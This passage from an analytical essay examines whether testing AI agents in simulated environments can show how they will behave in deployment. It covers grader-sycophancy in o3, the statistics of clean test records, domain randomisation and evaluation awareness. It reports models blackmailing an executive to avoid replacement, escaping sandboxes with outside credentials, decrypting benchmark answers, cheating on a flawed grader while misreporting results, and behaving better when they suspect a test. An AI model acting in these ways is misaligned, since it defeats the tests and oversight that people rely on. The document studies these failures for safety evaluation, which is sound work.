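Suppose the first copy uses the compact form in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%. The gap is then 50 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader. A model that served the developer would have a negative gap. If the documents had only made the compact form more familiar, both copies would use it more and the gap would stay near zero.

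The researchers applied this to several stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. As capability training continued, the model increasingly sided with the grader against both users and developers. Its preferences changed much less in pairings that left out the grader. One late version, asked for a random odd number, noticed stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

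The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the job without the tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents had described the grader as rewarding honesty or as rewarding finishing the job by any means. The early version was much less sensitive to this.

To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to flatter the user, the grader or the developer. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to flatter. The study doesn't show that finished models behave like the o3 versions, since safety training might reduce the effect or only make it harder to see.

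The o3 result makes it more plausible that a network can represent serving someone as a general relation, as the obedience argument assumes. A CoinRun agent shows no sign of anything so abstract, but the o3 versions learned what the grader supposedly liked by reading about it, then acted on that in the programs they wrote. Opposite documents led to opposite choices, which a fixed set of coding habits couldn't explain. The model seems to have had something like the common rule for acting on somebody's wishes, but it applied the rule to the grader.

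A helper built on a language model, then, can probably represent a principal's wishes, but it is less certain that those wishes control what it does. The dispatcher, for example, could represent the Charter's rule well enough to quote it, but still hired the cheapest crew. With a helper trained from scratch in game worlds, both are in doubt, because it might never form the general idea of a principal's wishes.

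The helper's developers could use the o3 test if their agent can read. They would tell one copy that the game's code rewards deep wells while the farmer wants a shallow one, tell another copy the reverse, and compare how deep each one digs.

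## How much confidence many varied environments can give

The test with the two wells checks for one particular fault. The developers could also run the helper through thousands of new games and count how often it fails a character. A long record without failures would give an upper bound on how often the helper is likely to fail in similar games, but people could easily infer too much from it.

### Three thousand clean games

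Let $p$ be the probability that the helper fails in a game drawn at random from those the developers can generate. If they draw $n$ games independently, the probability of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the developers look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record becomes that unlikely:

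$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ games without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. With 3,000 such games, the limit is about 0.1%.

Even a 0.1% failure rate can mean many failures if an agent is widely used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate, a rough method that assumes independent uses and unchanging conditions. At 0.1%, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. An accounting firm could tolerate 1,000 misfiled letters but not 1,000 emptied bank accounts. The helper's true failure rate may be far lower, but 3,000 clean games aren't enough to show that. To lower the limit to one failure in a million uses, the developers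 would need three million clean games.

Testing can't practically rule out very rare failures. Suppose one helper would empty the account in one game out of a million, and another never would. The dangerous one gets through 3,000 games without a failure 99.7% of the time, so a clean record does little to distinguish the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result isn't informative, however varied the prompts are. This threshold applies to whatever the testers count as harm, so a stricter judge can help. For example, if the developers also count games in which the helper opened the strongbox and then closed it again, the failures may be common enough to measure.

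The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the developers test one version of the helper. In practice they would fix it after each failure and try again. Suppose they go through 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of 3,000 clean games, so the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Testers would need about 6,000 clean games from each version to keep the overall chance of being fooled at 5%. The same problem affects Cannell's plan to try many designs in simboxes and keep the best.

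Developers may also be tempted to stop testing as soon as the results look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that allows for this. After every test, it updates an upper limit on the probability that the next test will produce a failure nobody has seen before. Testing ends when this limit drops below a threshold chosen in advance. The limit holds at every step simultaneously, so developers may stop whenever they like. In the basic version, though, the test inputs must still be independent draws from one distribution.

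### A thousand levels from ten engines

Tests of AI systems are often not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined evaluations in which AI developers reported zero or nearly zero events. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. These counts can't be used directly as $n$ in the formula above. A bare "0%" is even less useful, since it might mean none out of ten or a small number rounded down.

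Simulated worlds have the same problem. Suppose the developers make 1,000 levels, 100 in each of 10 game engines. An engine is the software that determines a game's physics and what its characters can do. If the characters in one engine can't own anything valuable, none of its 100 levels will show whether the helper steals.

The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if two levels from the same engine are no more alike in their results than any other two levels, and 1 if they always give the same result. With $n$ levels in total and $m$ from each engine, the number of independent levels they are worth is roughly

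$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 levels give as much evidence as about 20 independent levels ($1000/50.5$). The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 15%.

This is an approximation, using a formula from survey research that describes how clustering affects the precision of an average. The 15% limit is close to the worst case, in which a few bad engines account for all the failures. If the failures are spread more evenly, the limit could be several times lower.

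The developers would gain much more from new engines than from new levels:

| Engines | Levels from each | Worth about | Limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 levels | 15% |
| 100 | 10 | 180 levels | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 levels | 0.3% |

Making a million levels with the original ten engines would barely help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed 20, the number of engines divided by $\rho$. Similarly, if a language model writes five hundred text scenarios from a handful of templates, the number of templates may matter more than the number of scenarios.

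A clean record gives no information about $\rho$, because the developers can see whether failures cluster only after they have some failures. Until then, they have to guess $\rho$ from what they know about the engines.

### From the games to the firm

Even if the games are perfectly independent, they can't tell the developers anything about the accounting firm unless the developers know how the firm's situations compare with the simulated ones.

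Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the game generator produces situation $w$, and $Q(w)$ the probability that the firm does. Let $f(w)$ be the probability that the helper fails in it. Some share $\varepsilon$ of the firm's situations never come up in the games at all. Among those that do, let $W$ be the largest value of $Q(w)/P(w)$, meaning the largest factor by which any situation is more common at the firm. Then

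$$p_{\text{real}} = \sum_w Q(w) f(w) \;\le\; \varepsilon + W\,p_{\text{sim}},$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the failure rate in the games. For situations outside the games, the formula assumes the worst, that the helper always fails. This adds at most $\varepsilon$. Every other situation is at most $W$ times as common at the firm as in the games, so together these add at most $W$ times the simulated failure rate.

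Suppose the developers have limited $p_{\text{sim}}$ to 0.1%, and 2% of the firm's situations have no counterpart in the games. Letters from fraudsters make up one in a thousand situations in the games but one in fifty at the firm, and nothing else differs by a larger factor. So $W = 20$, and the limit on real failures is

$$2\% + 20 \times 0.1\% = 4\%,$$

which is forty times the limit in the games. More clean games would reduce the second part, but the 2% would stay however many the developers ran.

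Testing in the games doesn't reveal $\varepsilon$ or $W$. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, warns that such limits rest on "modeling and transport assumptions that audits do not test". Transport means applying a result from one set of conditions to another. Fraudsters make $W$ especially hard to estimate because one who finds a letter that works will send it again and again, so a letter that almost never came up in the games may become common at the firm.

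A difference that looks harmless can produce the worst case for this calculation. Suppose every game shows a small clock in the corner of the screen, and the firm's software doesn't. A situation includes everything the helper can see, so none of the firm's situations occur in the games. Then $\varepsilon = 1$, and the formula allows a failure rate of up to 100%, even after three million clean games.

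This doesn't mean that the helper will fail. If its network ignores the clock, the developers can leave the clock out of their description of a situation, and $\varepsilon$ goes back to 2%. But the games couldn't test that assumption, since the clock was there every time. The developers could remove the clock from half the games and see whether anything changes. They would have to do the same for every other sign that separates the games from the firm, and some, such as the absence of real money, are harder to remove.

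A helper that uses such a sign to decide how to behave makes the problem worse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that adopts a single policy whenever it infers that someone is testing it. Let $S$ be the fact of whether the model is safe, $\pi$ the policy it adopts under test, and $O$ everything the testers observe. The safety of the model can affect the observations only through the policy, so

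$$I(S; O) \le I(S; \pi),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. If safe and unsafe models adopt the same polite policy under test, the right-hand side is zero, and the testers learn nothing about safety from any combination of tests.

### How variety removes proxies

Varied environments are more useful in training than in testing, because in training they can change what the helper learns. Suppose the helper might learn the proxy goal "help whoever is wearing a hat". In many games, the person with the hat will happen to be the principal, so the helper will lose points for following the proxy only in the other games.

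Let $q$ be the probability that a proxy agrees with the intended goal throughout a randomly drawn environment. If training discards a proxy the first time it costs any reward, the proxy survives $n$ independent environments with probability $q^n$. Out of $K$ candidate proxies, the expected number of survivors is

$$K q^n.$$

With a million candidates and $q = 0.9$, bringing this below 0.01 takes about 175 environments. A billion candidates would take only 66 more. Proxies that are nearly always right take more environments to eliminate. For a million candidates, $q = 0.99$ requires about 1,800 and $q = 0.999$ about 18,400, but a simulator could produce that many in an afternoon.

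This is probably the best mathematical argument for training in many simulated worlds. It also explains why the CoinRun agent's proxy survived training, since $q$ was exactly 1 and $1^n$ is 1 for any $n$. The helper's games have constants too. The game always ends, the character's wish is always simple enough for a programmer to write down, and the server always stores the score as a number in its memory. A proxy that relies on one of these constants will survive any number of games. To remove that proxy, the developers have to notice the constant and build some games without it, which brings $q$ below 1.

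The calculation is also too optimistic because a network can keep a proxy after a mistake and add an exception to it. Suppose a helper that follows people with hats loses points in a desert world, where everyone wears one. It might learn to follow people with hats except in deserts. Training would have produced that rule to fit the worlds it used, and the original list of candidates didn't include it.

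### Clues that cancel out

Researchers who study invariance treat this problem more precisely. They assume that some features of a situation have the same relation to the right answer in every environment, while the relation of others changes. For the helper, a character's request might be a feature of the first kind and the colour of the character's hat one of the second. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features for which the same prediction rule works best in every environment. Ideally, a helper trained this way would ignore hat colour, because the best way to use it changes between environments.

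Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this succeeds. Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of changeable features. They give the method unlimited data from each environment, so only the number of environments can hold it back. If the features combine linearly in what the network sees, then under mild conditions the method finds the right rule when

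$$E > d_e.$$

With fewer environments, the best solution it can find relies on the changeable features.

For example, suppose that waving and a red hat both hint that a character wants help. In a harbour world, waving is a clue of strength 3 and the hat a clue of strength 1. In a mountain world, the strengths are reversed. Neither clue is stable, but their sum has strength 4 in both worlds, so it looks like a feature that holds everywhere. The sum also improves the helper's predictions in both worlds, so training encourages the helper to use it. In a third world, waving has strength 2 and the hat has none, so the sum has strength 2, which reveals an instability that the first two worlds couldn't.

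The estimate of 175 environments assumed a fixed list of proxies. If training can combine clues in whatever way fits the training environments, the number of environments has to grow with the number of clues. A network that picks up 10,000 incidental clues would need at least 10,001 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more changeable features than training environments. Simulation has an advantage here because new environments are easy to generate, but they have to differ in how the clues work, so another thousand levels from an engine in which red hats always mean the same thing wouldn't count.

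Without the assumption that features combine linearly, the results are much worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features in a region around each training environment and all the features everywhere else. These regions contain nearly all the training data, so the predictor looks almost identical to one that uses only stable features everywhere. The number of examples needed to tell them apart could grow exponentially with the number of changeable features. In a moderately different environment, the predictor acts like one trained without regard to invariance. If the changeable features now correlate with the correct answer in the opposite direction, it gets almost everything wrong.

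This is worryingly similar to a helper that serves its principal in anything resembling a game but does something else at the firm. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and that the method could favor it, but not that training would produce one. The team also notes that the problem disappears if the training environments roughly cover the whole range of possible ones. But in that case, ordinary training should work about as well.

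Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of the method can also miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems, and then do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Researchers have proposed many other methods for learning from several environments at once. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the data. The comparison used seven collections of images, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all the domains but one and tested them on the remaining one. Across 45,900 trained networks, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point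 on average.

Part of the reason can be seen in one of the image collections, which contains handwritten digits whose colour is an unreliable clue to the right answer. Invariant risk minimisation was right 51.8% of the time, about the same as ordinary training at 52.0%. But every such method has settings that someone must choose, and when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose them using results from the held-back domain, accuracy rose to 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training with settings chosen the same way. So the method could do considerably better, but only with information that developers wouldn't have before deployment. To choose settings this way, the helper's developers would first have to deploy it at the firm.

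These were image classifiers, tiny by current standards, and a large language model may generalise better. The comparison gives some reason to think so, since a larger network with careful ordinary training beat every previously published result. Greater general ability may improve robustness more than a clever method does.

Still, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method, whatever the size of the network, assumes that something stays the same between training and use. The training data can't confirm that assumption. They ask why anyone should expect a network that has seen only photographs to recognise cartoons. People who train an agent on farmers and hermits and expect it to serve accountants should be able to answer the same kind of question.

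### Randomising the physics

Roboticists have had more success with variety. In domain randomisation, they train a robot's controller across many simulations with randomly varied physics and appearance. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that with enough variation the network would work on the real world as if it were one more version of the simulation. They trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

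OpenAI took the idea much further with a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's controller only in simulation. An existing program worked out which faces to turn, so the controller had to learn to turn them without dropping the cube. Training began with a single simulated environment and automatically widened the range of variation whenever the controller performed well.

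A version of the vision system trained without random variation misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With random variation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality, so a developer who looked only at the simulated results would have chosen the version that was much less accurate in reality.

The team also measured how wider variation affected the control of the hand, using a simpler task in which the hand had to rotate a block into one position after another. A trial ended after 50 successes at the latest. The averages come from 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones for each controller:

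| Range of variation in training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The controller with the hand-picked range and the one with the large automatic range trained for about the same time and did about equally well in simulation. On the robot, one was five times as good as the other. (The controller with the largest range also trained for much longer, so variation can't take all the credit for its result.)

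With help from sensors inside the Rubik's cube, the best controller completed half of a thorough scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. With cameras alone, it completed half in 20% of trials and all of it in none. Each setup had only ten trials, and two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The hand seems to have succeeded because its controller could infer the properties of the environment it was in. The controller had a memory, and it got faster over the first few moves of each trial. When Akkaya and colleagues wiped the memory in the middle of a simulated trial, the controller slowed down and then recovered. They could read the approximate size of the cube from the memory with over 80% accuracy, although nobody had trained the controller to store it. The controller could also keep working on the real robot when the researchers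 put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe.

### Why domain randomisation works, and when

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, explain this success mathematically. They treat a simulator as a family of environments with adjustable properties, such as friction. They assume that the real environment, $M^*$, belongs to the family, though the agent doesn't know which member it is. The gap between simulation and reality is

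$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^*(M^*) - V^\pi(M^*),$$

where $V^*(M^*)$ is the best score anyone could get in reality and $V^\pi(M^*)$ is what the trained policy $\pi$ gets. If training has found the policy with the best average over the family, then for any sufficiently small distance $d$,

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) \le \frac{C}{\nu_d} + L d.$$

Here $\nu_d$ is the probability that a random simulation lies within distance $d$ of the real environment, and $L$ limits how quickly the policy's score can change as the environment does. $C$ is the largest gap in any simulation between the best possible score and the score of some reference policy. Chen and colleagues have in mind a reference policy that first explores to identify its environment and then acts accordingly, so it needs a memory.

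The division by $\nu_d$ matters most. Suppose $C$ is 2 points. If one simulation in ten resembles reality, the first part of the limit is 20 points, and if one in a thousand does, it is 2,000. If none does, there is no limit. The earlier example of the clock in the corner of the screen showed the same problem. Widening the range of simulations makes it more likely that reality falls within it, but also makes simulations close to reality rarer. OpenAI's results suggest that, for a robot hand, the greater chance of including reality mattered more.

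The guarantee also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the gap can be as large as the whole score. A policy that learns about its environment by trying things has to be able to recover from what it tries. A robot arm can usually return to where it started, but the helper can't get back a payment it has sent to a fraudster.

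### Newer robots and simulated networks

Robot hands have improved a great deal since 2019. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a hand that completed 99% of 300 attempted turns and solved all ten cubes it tried, in a little over two minutes each. The cubes had only two pieces along each edge, and the hand could put them down on a table to change its grip, so the results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. More importantly, the controller learned from 435 successful turns that people had made by steering the real hand, not from simulation. Simulation remains very useful for walking, as Figure's robot showed, but a few hundred real examples can apparently train a capable controller for a task that is hard to simulate.

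Agents that work on computers can have trouble transferring even from one simulator to another. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained agents to test the security of simulated computer networks, then moved them to other simulators without retraining. One agent succeeded 99.1% of the time in its original simulator but only 47.4% of the time in a fairly similar one, even after the researchers had translated what it saw and did into the new simulator's terms. Another agent, with an extra component that learned to make the two simulators look alike, succeeded only 60.5% of the time in the original simulator but did about as well as the first agent in the new one, at 45.2%.

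In a simulator that differed more, the translation alone never succeeded, but adding the extra component gave 20 successes out of 20. By the $3/n$ rule, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%. Saika and colleagues leave full results on realistic copies of computer networks for later work.

Making the simulators look alike tended to weaken the signal that marked the agent's target, so the researchers kept that signal out of the component that did this and passed it to the agent unchanged. This bears on alignment because the agent's goal, unlike its skill, carried over by the researchers' design rather than through learning.

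### From friction to wishes

Supporters of training on many principals often compare it to the robot hand, and the comparison is partly right. The hand learned to work out the size of whatever cube it was holding, and supporters hope the helper will likewise work out what each new principal wants. The hand's results make it more likely that this skill would carry over to the accounting firm, provided that what the accountants want falls within the range covered by the games.

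Making sure that simulations cover the real world is harder for people's wishes than for physics. OpenAI's simulations varied gravity between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, and the engineers knew that the real value was about 9.8. They could also measure a cube and check that its size was within the simulated range. Nobody has a complete list of everything people might want or every temptation a job might offer, so nobody can check whether the firm falls within the range of simulated worlds.

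Small errors also tend to matter less in physics. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the hand's grip will usually be slightly worse. But if the helper gets one digit of the account number wrong when paying an invoice, the whole payment is lost.

The larger difference is how the agent finds out about its mistakes. When the hand misjudges the cube, the cube slips, and the hand can try another grip. The helper that hides clients' complaints gets no such correction, and adapting to the firm would only make it better at hiding them.

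The ability to recognise an environment lets the hand adjust to the real world, as its engineers want, but it could be a problem in a helper. A helper that becomes good at working out which of ten thousand simulated worlds it is in may also become good at recognising that it has left simulation. If it behaved well only in simulation, domain randomisation would have helped train the skill it needs to tell when it can stop behaving well.

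## Whether agents can tell a test from the real world

If the helper always noticed that it had left simulation, it could follow a separate policy at the accounting firm, and its behaviour in the games would be no evidence of what that policy was. Current models recognise some tests and miss others, so it is harder to judge how much this weakens the evidence from simulation.

Let $d$ be the share of tests that the helper takes for tests, and $a$ the share of real jobs that it wrongly takes for tests. It misbehaves at rate $m_T$ when it thinks it is in a test and at rate $m_R$ when it thinks the job is real. Overall, its rates of misbehaviour are

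$$F_{\text{test}} = d\,m_T + (1-d)\,m_R, \qquad F_{\text{real}} = a\,m_T + (1-a)\,m_R,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$F_{\text{real}} - F_{\text{test}} = (d-a)(m_R-m_T).$$

Suppose the helper recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real jobs for tests. It hides clients' complaints in 5% of the jobs it thinks are real, and never when it suspects a test. Its developers will see it hide complaints in 1% of tests, but it will hide them in 4.5% of real jobs at the firm.

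The formula assumes that the tests otherwise resemble the firm's work. Its first factor depends on how well the helper detects tests, and its second on how much the helper's behavior depends on whether it believes it is being tested. Tests mislead only if neither factor is zero. They would not mislead about an agent that recognizes every test but behaves honestly anyway, or about one that would steal whenever nobody is watching but can't tell when that is.

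The formula does not include what the agent writes about its suspicions, although developers find this easiest to count. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 publicly downloadable models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

### Picking out the tests

The simplest way to measure detection is to show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. It scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues,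 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and newer tests. They chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, because a wording that works well with one model can fail with another. Some of the questions never mention testing. One asks whether a subtly wrong answer would have caused anyone concrete harm. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

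The scores partly reflect writing style. When six models judged real conversations, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, so a model's score depends on which model's conversations the researchers used. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this effect.

A model that correctly distinguishes a test from real use when asked may not make that distinction while working. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. The scores are an upper limit only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

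### What models write and what they leave out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have another model search this text for remarks about being in a test. These remarks can become rarer even as models get better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 had raised the possibility unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. Anyone who counted only the remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

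Developers can also look inside the network for signs that the model suspects a test. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, and hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the results. In 6.5% of turns in Anthropic's behavioural tests, the internal signals suggested awareness but the output didn't mention it. Both showed awareness in 0.3% of turns, and only the output did in 0.8%. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. So when the internal signs were clear, the output usually didn't mention a test. But the internal method also missed nearly three quarters of the turns in which the output explicitly mentioned one, so it probably missed some of the turns in which the output didn't.

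It is hard to check such methods, because nobody knows for certain what a model recognised in a given case. Donnelly and colleagues tried to address this by building a model that shows when it believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it to leave both the sign and any talk of tests out of its reasoning, so that it adds the sign to its answer without explaining why. The sign appeared in 94.3% of its answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, when the instructions stated that the conversation was a test, and in 5.0% when they did not.

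The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the network's internal activity before the sign appeared. They used three families of methods, including ten simple classifiers, and none consistently beat chance. The case was meant to be easy because the model relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems to find the opposite, since a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of all six models it studied. But separating the prompts is easier than detecting whether a model believes it is being tested. A model may treat an exam question as an ordinary request, and the classifier could still label it a test by picking up on features of the question itself.

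More recent Claude models say more often that they suspect a test, so silence isn't a general trend. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more than earlier models did. With Mythos 5, Anthropic again found that the model was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

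### When suspicion changes conduct

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models working as a company's email assistant had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. The model blackmailed more often in runs where it wrote that the scenario was real than in runs where it wrote that the scenario was a test.

We would expect this from an agent with two policies, but it doesn't show that suspecting a test caused the models to refrain from blackmail, because nobody assigned them their beliefs. A model that happens to reason more carefully on one run may be more likely both to suspect a test and to decide against blackmail.

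*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, comes closer to showing a cause. The researchers trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction, and then tested them in many environments unlike those used in training. Covert actions became much rarer but didn't disappear. This is probably the closest experiment so far to the helper's plan of teaching honesty in some simulated worlds and checking it in others.

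The researchers also edited the models' reasoning. According to the summary in *Xeno-Interpretability*, explicit thoughts about being in a test could reduce covert actions, and removing those thoughts could increase them. Some of the good behaviour in the unfamiliar environments may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. To separate this effect from honesty, testers would have to compare the models before and after training with their suspicion of being tested held at the same level.

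To reduce Claude Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals associated with tests and reran its behavioural audits. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, while other results changed little, according to the system card that Anthropic published with the model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. But the suppression mostly reduced what the model wrote about tests and had less effect on awareness it did not put into writing, so the true effect of suspicion on its behaviour could be larger.

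Other studies find hardly any effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which inserting suspicion into the reasoning of downloadable models, or deleting it, changed their answers only slightly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they thought someone was observing them.

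Some newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Within two days, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) had tested it in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%.

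Telling a model that it is in a test pushes $d$ towards 1, so the drop gives a rough minimum for $m_R - m_T$. For Fable 5.2, that minimum is 27 percentage points. However, peralice used a single environment and calls the work very tentative, and the extra line may have reduced cheating by hinting that it was unwelcome.

Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other traps, but it did cheat on a programming task that had a flawed grader and wasn't designed as a trap. It also described some of its solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code. This too is what we would expect from an agent that was good at spotting traps but no more honest than before.

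Anthropic's own results could also reflect either better alignment or the model recognising a test. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

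Recognition alone could in principle produce the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.1 recognised none of the scenarios, and the new model differs only in that it recognises 85% of them and stays inside the sandbox when it does. The rate would then fall from 21% to about 3%.

That much recognition seems unlikely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the system card for a different set of tests. In 43% of those transcripts, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. An eight-point increase seems too small to explain a sevenfold drop in escapes, so the model has probably improved as well. But cheema points out that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

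Recognising a test sometimes makes a model behave worse, so the direction of the effect can't be assumed. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and decrypted the answers. A model may also misbehave because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. In both cases $m_T$ is larger than $m_R$, and the tests make the agent look worse than it would be at work.

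### Clues in the task and clues in the surroundings

An agent can recognise a test from the task it is given or the environment it works in. For example, the agent might find it odd that a client wants $2 million moved at midnight, or notice that every reply to its emails arrives exactly one second after it sends them.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found a way to study these clues separately. They started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's commands. These simulations can be unconvincing, so the researchers made the test environment resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the same kinds of tools and requests.

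They then took real Claude Code sessions by the institute's staff, had a model summarise what each person wanted done, and ran those ordinary tasks in the simulation. Because the tasks matched, a model could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones only by differences in the environment.

When models saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to say which was the test, most did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Style may have affected this comparison too, because Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself.

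The tasks made it much easier to recognize a test. The institute mainly wanted to know whether models would sabotage safety research, so it asked them to help with projects such as making an AI less inclined to preserve itself. Models easily distinguished these sessions from the staff's everyday programming, often because the stakes seemed so high. When allowed to reason first, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of these sessions, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

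Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it, and these scenarios gave the models reasons to doubt that.

Better software can't remove the clue an agent gets from the situation being tested. Developers most want to test an agent in situations where it could do serious damage, and those situations are rare in ordinary work. An agent that knows what ordinary work looks like therefore has grounds for suspicion, even if the simulated office, emails and bank all look perfect.

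### Making tests more realistic

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of making Petri's tests harder to recognise. The tested model is shown a simulated session and a real one and asked which is more realistic. The realism win rate is how often it picks the simulated one, so a rate of 50% means it couldn't tell them apart.

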